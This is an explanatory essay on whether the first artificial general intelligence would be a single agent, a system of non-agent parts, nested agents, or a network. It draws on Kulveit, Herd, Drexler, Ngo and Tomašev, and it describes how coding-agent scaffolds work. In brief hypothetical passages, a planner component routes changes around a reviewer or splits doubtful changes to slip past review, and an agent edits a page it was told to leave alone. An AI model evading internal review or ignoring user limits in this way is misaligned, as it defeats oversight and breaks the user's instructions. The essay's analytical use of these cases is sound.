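# Would the first artificial general intelligence be one agent or a system of specialised parts?

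## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people routinely do. Many researchers expect the first one to develop from foundation models, the large neural networks behind products such as Claude and GPT. They disagree about whether to describe the result as one agent, a machine with many specialised parts, a hierarchy of agents inside agents, or a network of systems with different owners.

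The disagreement can be narrow, as an exchange from November 2024 shows. *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post by Jan Kulveit written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, called for a theory of agents that contain other agents. Kulveit co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, where he works on the mathematics of systems that combine humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, commented on the post. He asked whether Kulveit expected the first AGIs to be hierarchies of subagents, meaning agents that are parts of a larger agent, and whether the alignment of whatever is at the top wasn't the key question in any case.

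Kulveit answered that he expected the "first AGI" to be composite in much the way a single human mind is. Herd replied that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He granted that you can model a mind that way, but said the model is of little use. He expected the first AGIs to have separate components with different capabilities and tendencies, but thought that treating any of them as an agent would be of little use either.

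Herd and Kulveit both accept that an AGI would have parts, and Herd is if anything more committed to this view. *Real AGI* (2024) argues that human cognition comes from several brain subsystems working together, and that AI is likely to advance by adding memory, deliberation and other capacities to a language model. Herd also expects the resulting system to be coherent and goal-directed as a whole. He and Kulveit disagree about whether any part of the system can also be described as coherent and goal-directed.

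### Construction and description

People often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether the working system has separable parts, and which ones. An engineer can answer this by reading the code, or by removing a part and measuring what the system can no longer do. The second is whether it is useful to treat the parts, the whole, both or neither as agents. Answering this requires trying each description to see which predicts behaviour, because knowing how the system is built doesn't settle it.

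A system may contain more or fewer agents than it has separately built parts. A car has thousands of parts, none of which is an agent. Kulveit suggests that a single trained AI might hold something like several smaller AIs, one that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness, though nobody built them separately. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* gives the example of an imaginary firm run entirely by AIs. An observer can describe the firm as a market, a prediction system or a single utility maximiser, though its construction is the same in each case. The choice of description isn't necessarily arbitrary, since the descriptions may differ considerably in what they predict and how much work they take to apply.

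### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and some favour one answer over the other. Herd defines it with the acronym "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", meaning a system that deliberates, reflects on its own thinking, pursues explicit goals without close direction and keeps learning from experience. Kulveit's reply does not define the term. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment, on its own behalf, in almost every situation it meets. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) requires only a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. OpenAI's definition, which Ajeya Cotra quotes in Planned Obsolescence, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

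Definitions of AGI also differ in how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten equally weighted cognitive domains. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) sets a lower bar for what it calls minimal AGI. Such a system at least matches the average human working alone, in both competence and the ability to coordinate with others, but does not beat the best human at every task.

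A marketplace of cooperating programs could meet the definition of AGI given by Tomašev and colleagues. It could hardly meet Minai's, however capable it became, because Minai defines AGI as an agent, and Herd's word "entities" has a similar effect. Part of the disagreement over what AGI will be is therefore about how to define the term. The broad definition in terms of tasks leaves open whether AGI would be one agent or a system of parts, which is a good reason to prefer it.

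People also disagree about whether any system of late 2026 meets one of these definitions. When GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thinks "we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Ethan Mollick's verdict on Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was "almost". Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

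A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. A component is any separable part of the working system, such as a model, a memory store, a tool or a checking step. A composite system is one whose abilities depend on several components working together.

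Scaffolds can greatly affect a system's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and infer its goals without instructions in words. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. The adapter would not ordinarily be called an agent, yet it raised the score by 37 points. This is evidence that ability can depend on components outside the model, but not that those components have goals.

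The word "agent" is ambiguous. Engineers use it for almost any foundation model with a scaffold that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, though "language model agent" is more exact. Kulveit and Herd are instead arguing about whether ascribing beliefs and goals to a thing helps to predict its behaviour.

### Three ways to predict a chess app

That sense of the word comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances one can take to predict a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, one would work out a chess app's next move from the voltages in the phone's chip, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on knowing that the program looks up its first few moves in a stored table of openings, then searches ahead and scores the positions. From the intentional stance, one treats the app as if it had beliefs about the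 board and wanted to win, and predicts that it will take an undefended queen. A player who has never seen the code can make that last prediction and will usually be right, so the app counts as an agent for purposes of prediction.

The chess app's table of openings is not an agent. It is a list of moves, so we can predict everything it will do from the design stance, and supposing that it wants to win doesn't improve the prediction. The app as a whole is therefore an agent made of parts that are not agents. Herd expects roughly the same of AGI, on a much larger scale.

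Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what turns a collection of agents into a larger agent, so he uses Dennett's test, which asks whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. In the post, Claude proposes three cases and Kulveit accepts them. An ant colony may be easier to predict as something trying to survive and grow than from the encounters of individual ants. A corporation has strategies and beliefs about its market. A random crowd is better modelled using the behaviour of individuals and the physics of crowds. Kulveit uses "hierarchical agency" for systems with at least two layers, a superagent and the subagents that make it up, where it is useful to treat both as agents. The superagent need not be the stronger of the two. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency, but not much.

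Herd applies the same test but concludes that the model is not very useful, so the disagreement is at least partly empirical. It turns on whether ascribing goals to a component improves predictions once one already knows what the component can do and how it tends to go wrong. The evidence on human minds is a separate subject, and for AI systems the answer depends on the component. Usefulness also comes in degrees and varies with the purpose. A description that helps one person foresee a conflict between two parts may not help another find a bug. Herd allows that the metaphor of subagents might lead to a really useful analysis, but thinks it an inefficient direction to look in.

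### Four answers

Minai argues that AGI will be one agent. He takes animals, especially humans, as the only general intelligence that exists, and expects an artificial one to need what they have: perception, cognition, behaviour and drives, with memory to integrate them. These are components, but the animal as a whole has the goals. Commercial practice seems to fit this view. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, observe that developers mostly aim at a single, maximally powerful model rather than a team or community of models. This is weaker support than it looks, because a laboratory can aim at one model and still sell it inside a composite system.

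Herd describes a system whose parts are not agents, while Kulveit describes agents made up of other agents. Richard Ngo holds a view related to Kulveit's, which he calls coalitional agency, that an agent is a set of cooperating and competing subagents at every scale.

The remaining answer is that the first AGI would be a network. Tomašev and colleagues call this patchwork AGI: a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI, that pass each task to whichever member does it best. In their example of a financial report, one agent delegates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first writes up the result. They worry most about general ability appearing without warning in a network that nobody planned as a whole. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, and might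 have no clear moment of arrival. One would recognise it when the network routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains. *The gathering swarm* (2025), published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, also describes AGI as a distributed ecosystem of cooperating agents, but concedes that the distributed systems it cites as forerunners lack the agency that general intelligence requires.

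| Answer | What it treats as an agent | Who holds it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole | Minai | The system's goals shift with whichever part is handling the task, so no single set of goals predicts its choices |
| Parts without agency | The whole; the parts matter for their abilities and tendencies | Herd | Ascribing a goal to a part predicts behaviour that knowledge of its design does not |
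| Agents within agents | The whole and at least some parts | Kulveit; Ngo | Goals add nothing to forecasts at one of the two levels |
| A network of separately owned systems | The members, and perhaps the network | Tomašev and colleagues; Bank Underground | One developer's system does the full range of tasks before any network of lesser systems does |

The four answers are not equally opposed. "One agent" and "parts without agency" are similar, since both treat the whole system as a single agent, but they differ over how much one needs to know about what is inside it. The network answer is mainly a claim about how the system is built and who owns it, so someone could accept it and still debate whether the network is an agent.

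### One coding system, described four ways

Suppose a company asks an AI coding system to make a slow web page load faster without changing what the page shows. The system has a planner, a foundation model instructed to divide up the job and write the changes. A memory stores notes on the company's code and returns the ones that look most relevant. A test runner, which is an ordinary program, runs the code and reports which tests passed. A reviewer, the same foundation model with different instructions, reads each change and accepts it or sends it back.

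Arrangements like this are already in use. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that when he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it assigned some agents to criticise the text and others to check its factual claims against the source material.

The single-agent view treats the coding system as one agent whose goal is to make the page load faster. The system will try storing results for reuse, and if the tests fail, it will try something else. On this view, when the reviewer rejects a change, the system is reconsidering its own work. This description may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether the job will get done.

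Herd's view includes the components, so it covers some failures that the customer's description would miss. For example, the memory might return the most similar note instead of the most recent one, causing the planner to call a function that the company deleted last month. The reviewer might tend to approve long changes without checking them carefully. These facts about capability and tendency predict specific errors without anyone having to suppose that the memory wants anything.

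Someone who sees agents within agents would add that the planner's goal is to finish the job, while the reviewer's is to let no fault through. They could then predict, for example, that the planner will cut a doubtful change into pieces small enough to pass review. Kulveit wants a formal theory that can express such conflicts, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its members. Hierarchical agency doesn't require every part to be an agent, so the memory and the test runner can be ordinary tools. The system doesn't need a fixed boss either. In the worked example of *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an optimiser picks teams from a pool of five agents. Messages go through the planner in one team and through the coder in another, which has a deployment task.

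In the network answer, different organisations run the parts. One laboratory might sell the planner, a security firm might rent out the reviewer to hundreds of customers, and a cloud provider might operate the test runner. The reviewer may then serve its owner's interests as well as those of the company using it. These services alone would make a coding system, not an AGI, but the claim is that a network with enough other specialists could cover the rest of what people do. Whether the network would have goals of its own is a separate question. Tomašev and colleagues allow for group agents whose goals differ from those of their members, as a corporation's can. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same possibility at a later stage, when each member is already an AGI.

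A simple experiment on the original system would bear on the disagreement between Herd and Kulveit. Experimenters could have the planner route its changes around the reviewer's usual checkpoint. If the reviewer still inspects only what arrives there, its behaviour could have been predicted from its design, and ascribing a goal to it added nothing. If it starts looking for the missing changes elsewhere, by means that nobody wrote into its instructions, then ascribing a goal to it gave the better prediction.

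## Why expect general ability to come from many specialised systems?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability would come from a growing collection of AI services, bounded systems that each perform some task for a user. He called the mature collection "comprehensive AI services". Researchers have usually pictured advanced AI as a single machine with a mind and a goal, a picture Drexler thought was based too closely on human beings.

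### Drexler's argument from research

AI systems come from research and development, in which teams of people collect data, choose a design, run the training, test the result and fix what went wrong. Each of these tasks has a definite product, and Drexler expected AI to take them over one by one. A program that proposes network designs doesn't need to know what the data-cleaning program is doing or have goals for the future of AI.

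Automated research then speeds itself up, because better AI makes better research tools, which make better AI. Earlier writers described this loop as one agent rewriting its own code. In Drexler's version, the loop runs through many separate programs and the people who direct them, and no system modifies itself. Engineers have long used machine tools to build better machine tools in much the same way.

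Once developing AI systems is itself a service, the collection of services can extend its own abilities. Suppose a hospital wants to read a new kind of scan and no existing system can do it. A generally intelligent person would learn how. Drexler's collection gets the same result by using its development services to build a system that reads the scan. He equates general intelligence with this capacity to develop new capabilities, so the collection as a whole can be generally intelligent even if no single system in it is.

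Agents come last, as one kind of product that the services could build. A customer might want a system that acts alone for weeks, but progress wouldn't depend on building one. Drexler also argued that a general agent would offer little that the services didn't already supply. By the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent services, some of which could help contain it.

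Drexler also argues that a system of services need not act like a single agent maximising a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), even if each service is an agent. For example, two firms' bidding programs can each be perfectly consistent in trying to win the same contract, yet there is no outcome that the pair is trying to bring about. Some systems might still act like one agent, and Drexler leaves the conditions for avoiding that to further study.

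Drexler's proposal is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. He thought people were already developing AI as services, and that continuing to do so would be safer. Even if he is right about safety, developers may not keep building AI this way.

### Would services lose to agents?

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and came away sceptical, but in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he was sympathetic to much of the forecast. He thought AI services might replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a program could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. His doubts were about what would come after that. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones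 are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo thought weak services would combine badly because many tasks can't be divided cleanly. He gave the example of the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. He had no objection to an AGI made of modules, unless people had to specify or at least understand the modules' roles and connections, because systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming hand-designed ones.

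Ngo also pointed out that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for nearly everything they do. If a legal service, a medical service and a tutoring service all need to read, reason and plan, it is probably more efficient to build those abilities once. A system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, since nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo thought such a system would be the sort of AGI people usually worry about, rather than a service.

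Even if services came first, Ngo expected the collection to become more like an agent as companies removed the people who slowed it down. A company whose chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice has no reason to keep the executive, and its owners may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous. Ngo was especially concerned about an overseer, the service that assigns work to all the others. It would need to understand the world broadly and run for long periods to carry out complex plans, so it would be the hardest service to keep bounded. Drexler could reply that the overseer might itself consist of bounded services. Ngo anticipated this, and thought the real disagreement would then be about whether the divided version could compete.

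The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that economic pressure would favour agents over "tool AIs", which only give answers for people to act on. A tool that recommends trades has to wait for a trader to approve each one, so a rival firm that lets its system trade directly will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that agents would be better at working things out, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. Firms would then turn their tools into agents even if none of them wanted to, because each would lose business by holding back.

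Pressure to make systems autonomous isn't quite pressure to build a single agent with open-ended goals. A trading system can act without supervision all day and still stop when the market closes. Branwen's argument undermines the hope that people will stay in the loop more than it undermines the claim that many systems will divide up the work.

### What language models changed

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. When he reviewed it in 2023, after GPT-4's release, he thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was nothing like what he had anticipated. He mainly revised his view of specialisation. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This generality made specialisation easier, because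 developers could fit the model to a role with further training on a narrower set of examples, or simply with instructions.

Part of his 2019 case was that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, because its builders would have to pack so many functions into one system. He now conceded that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. He worried, too, that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of a dangerous agent. But he kept the recommendation. He knew of no persuasive argument for preferring one powerful agent, and he expected the most versatile services to coordinate other models and come to function much like general agents.

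Ngo's point about shared faculties still looks right, though his view of training now seems less accurate. He found it natural to expect general ability from systems that learn as people do, by interacting freely with a world, but language models acquired much of their general ability from text, without acting at all.

Drexler's claim that AI would automate research can now be checked against figures from the laboratories. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success rates varied widely with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

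METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the same process at Anthropic. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in earlier years, and roughly estimated that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

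These results support Drexler's account of how AI would take over research. It is doing so task by task, and its uneven success rates are what one would expect if research is a bundle of separate jobs. The results give less support to his prediction that a variety of task-focused tools would do the work, because OpenAI's researchers use general coding agents for all of these tasks. The median researcher's daily usage came to $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. This spending on autonomy seems to reflect the pressure Branwen described, although OpenAI adds that people remain central to the research.

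### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner of their patchwork hypothesis, but they worry about a prospect he mostly welcomed. Drexler describes services that somebody commissioned, whereas a patchwork AGI could arise without anyone planning it. For this to happen, the agents must have complementary skills and be able to communicate, using specialists must be worthwhile, and there must be some way for work to reach the right agent.

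Agents built on the same model can have different skills. A scaffold written for one field contains knowledge of that field and forces the model to follow that field's usual way of reasoning, which may make the agent worse at other things. Developers who each want a good product for their own customers will therefore produce many specialised agents without coordinating.

The economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Whether this favours specialists also depends on how often they succeed and how much it costs to check their work. Suppose a company gives each task to a specialist first, checks the result, and passes the failures to a general model that always succeeds. If the specialist costs *s* and succeeds with probability *p*, the check costs *k* and the general model costs *g*, then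 the average cost per task is *s* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*g*. Trying the specialist first saves money only if *s* + *k* is less than *pg*.

Suppose a specialist costs 5 cents per task and succeeds 80% of the time, checking its work costs 10 cents, and the general model that handles the failures costs a dollar. The average cost per task is then 35 cents, much less than using the general model for everything. If the general model's price alone falls to 10 cents, the average is 17 cents, and the company should use the general model for every task. Tomašev and colleagues argue that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper, but in this example a slight saving wouldn't cover the cost of checking the work.

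Common protocols make agents easier to connect. The paper's examples are the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks. Without a standard, each of the 1,225 possible pairs among fifty agents might need its own connecting software, whereas a standard has to be added only once to each agent. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later. If it takes almost no work, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

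An orchestrator assigns work to the agents in a network. A better orchestrator could make AGI arrive suddenly, because it would put to use skills that were already scattered around the network. The paper also considers a network with no central orchestrator, in which agents find one another and buy the skills they lack. Some members of the network might be human. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow expert jobs or physical work, the result would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, according to the paper.

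In the financial report example, only one agent has a search tool and only one can run code, so no agent could have produced the report alone with the tools it had. But the group also has a weakness that no agent has alone, since one agent's mistake can mislead the others. If the agent that extracts the figures mistakes thousands for millions, the agent that analyses them will correctly calculate a trend from the wrong numbers, and the agent that writes the summary may not notice because it never opened the filings.

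But search and running code are only tools, and a general model can read a filing. One language model agent with search and a code interpreter could probably write the whole report. In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a harder assignment of the same kind. The model chose an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research, found public data, wrote the analysis code and estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project. The resulting 182-page paper wasn't publishable, but he thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

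The same difficulty affects the test for recognising a patchwork AGI, which depends on tasks that no member can solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents complete, and measuring how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information, which they call "intelligence cores". If the change is gradual, observers would have to follow the rate of growth.

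This all depends on what "alone" means. The agent that delegates the financial report can't write it alone because nobody gave it a search tool. With one, it could do much of what only the network could do before, even though no part of the network would have become less capable. Anyone applying the test would have to decide which tools count as part of each member, and different choices could give opposite results for the same network.

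### How close do single models come?

The case for the patchwork hypothesis rests in large part on the premise that no single model comes close to general ability. Tomašev and colleagues list the abilities that would be needed, including perception, reasoning, memory, creativity and an understanding of other minds, and found in December 2025 that no model or agent convincingly had all of them. As further evidence, they noted that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

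That figure is out of date. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Breadth has increased as well. Mollick uses AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. Besides the research paper, he had Fable 5.2 turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. It worked out how to control the device from the code of two existing apps and succeeded on the first try. He also asked it to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before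 they went out to bid. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

The remaining gaps are mostly in judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that are hard to score. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links this pattern to training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear.

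*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI's internal figures lend this some support, since a 46% success rate on tasks that take two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly three hours, far short of 27. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, as do the methods of estimating how long a person would need.

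*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group that published the study. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

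So the premise is now weak as a claim about breadth, though still reasonable as a claim about judgment. This is a difficulty for the patchwork hypothesis, which requires agents to have different gaps so that one can supply what another lacks. In Hong's study, an orchestrator that sent each task to whichever of the six models was best at it would still not have met the employee standard on any task. Several models working together on a single task might do better than the best one alone.

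The models do have different strengths elsewhere. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index, but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet they call it bad at software engineering. An orchestrator could make use of such differences, but these models are all generalists, and any of them could attempt the whole job.

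### Have general models absorbed the specialists?

In 2019, Drexler used translation as an example of a safe service that could reach superintelligent quality. By 2023, it was one of many tasks a language model could do. If general models keep taking over work that people once gave to narrow systems, a network's general ability will come mainly from its most general member rather than from its specialists.

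Robot control is a harder test of this than translation because it involves cameras and moving arms, not only text. In the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that the model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that its skill extended to robotics tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. Some purpose-built systems evidently still did better, and a simulated robot is easier to work with than a real one, but the score more than doubled from one version of a general model to the next.

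The best counterargument in favour of specialists is price. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Anthropic similarly recommends that its customers use Opus 5.5 for most tasks, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, and Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume jobs such as classification, routing and extraction. A company that buys everything from one laboratory may therefore end up with several models and a system to route work between them.

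However, the cheap models in such a system are small general models, and the company includes them to save money. Removing them would raise costs without much reducing what the system can do. So although the system is made of several models, it isn't evidence that general ability arises from combining them. The patchwork hypothesis is more convincing as a forecast of how people will buy and arrange AI than as an account of where general ability will first appear.

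Better training can't give a general model access to data or equipment that other organisations control. A hospital's agent can see patient records that the model's maker has never had, and a laboratory's agent can run instruments that nobody else controls. Tomašev and colleagues base part of their economic case on this dispersal of knowledge. For work that needs several organisations' data or equipment, a network of separately owned systems could remain necessary even if every member ran on the same very capable model.

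### Collectives after AGI

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026, shares an author, Matija Franklin, with the patchwork paper. It also shares many of its ideas, including agents that delegate by skill, automated corporations and economies of agents, but it uses them to explain what could happen after AGI rather than how AGI arises. It defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as one person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Large numbers of AGIs could then form collectives that amount to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is roughly a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

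The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since Tomašev and colleagues say only that AGI may first appear as a patchwork. But the papers do suggest looking for general ability in different places. A developer can test a single system for it before release, but if it arises in a network, there may be no developer able to test the whole.

*From AGI to ASI* also suggests that specialisation in present-day collectives is often superficial, because the members are general models with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Fable 5.2 worked this way on a large scale in an Anthropic experiment that Hindustan Times describes. It started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code, and the result was an operating system that boots on a laptop. A general model managed the division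 of work here, whereas Ngo had doubted that people could divide complex work in a way that would compete with a unified system.

People specialise for reasons that apply less strongly to AI. *From AGI to ASI* argues that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every relevant book. Training also takes people years, and someone who spends fifteen years becoming a surgeon can't spend the same years becoming a lawyer. One model can learn from the texts of both professions, and its owner can run as many copies as the work requires. Specialised AI might still be more efficient, and the paper leaves open how much that will matter.

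### Would an archipelago of experts count?

In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, asks whether a large enough set of specialists would already be a general intelligence. The paper is a reply to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their model case is the inverse square law, a single idea that covers gravity, electrostatics and sound. A vast collection of narrow calculators would not be intelligent by this standard, however many problems it solved.

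Kilov thinks people would mostly fail the standard too. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along different roads. They then asked how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, which presented the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another, the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, and all of them found it. Without that instruction, most people didn't notice that the story applied to the problem.

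Human expertise transfers poorly to unfamiliar problems. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart cases. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The more expert bridge players are, the harder they find it to adjust to arbitrary rule changes. Kilov concludes that expertise looks flexible mainly because experts have built up a huge stock of separate routines. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, then to be consistent we must also count an AI system made of millions of specialised modules as intelligent. He calls such a system an "archipelago of experts" and suggests that one may already be forming as narrow abilities accumulate.

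His evidence shows that people's existing skills transfer badly, but we can learn less from it about how people acquire new ones. The neurologist who misreads a heart case could have trained in cardiology, and the bridge player can learn the new rules with practice. A module that diagnoses retinal disease can't retrain itself to read contracts. If human generality lies largely in this ability to learn, a collection of specialised systems could match the performance of many experts and still lack the ability that makes each expert general.

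Kilov's case is stronger if AGI is defined by the tasks it can do. Enough islands would cover the range of things people routinely do, and no single person is at once an eye specialist, a supply-chain planner and a lawyer. The system would still have to send each task to the right island, and many ordinary jobs, such as the financial report, need several islands in turn. Kilov describes the bridges between islands as tenuous, so this part of the problem remains unsolved. An archipelago with a fixed set of experts also becomes less general as the world changes and new kinds of work appear. Drexler's services avoid this because they include one that builds new services.

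## What is a language model agent made of, and are its parts agents?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can't open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. The scaffold makes up for these limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it does so in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the reply contains a tool call, written in a fixed format that a program can read, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool call.

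### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the same loop in Claude Code with the request "fix the failing tests". Suppose a developer makes this request for an online shop's tests. The scaffold puts the request in the prompt as the goal. The model first plans to see what fails, find the cause, fix it and test again. In Codex, the model writes its plan by calling a tool that saves a list of steps, which the model can update later.

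The model then outputs a request to run the tests, and the result comes back as text. A £30 order with a 10% discount should come to 2,700, but the program returned 2,997. The model next requests the code that applies discounts, which subtracts 3. It also retrieves its notes from an earlier session, which are ordinary text files. One line records that the shop stores prices in pence, so the code was subtracting a discount in pounds from a price in pence. The model writes a correction, the scaffold applies it, and the tests run again. The discount is now right, but a different test fails because the receipt shows a discount of £300. That result is added to the prompt too, and the next step is to fix the receipt.

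The goal lasted through all these steps because the scaffold kept including it in the model's input. This can fail on long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a job fills the window, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. If the developer had asked the agent at the start to leave the receipts page alone, the agent might then have edited it anyway. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold reloads.

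### Herd's account of 2023

Seth Herd calls language model agents "language model cognitive architectures". In psychology, a cognitive architecture is a computational model of the mind built from separate capacities, such as memory and the selection of actions. LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference page that Herd edited, describes the language model as a "cognitive engine" to which developers add components that fill gaps in its abilities and make the whole system goal-directed.

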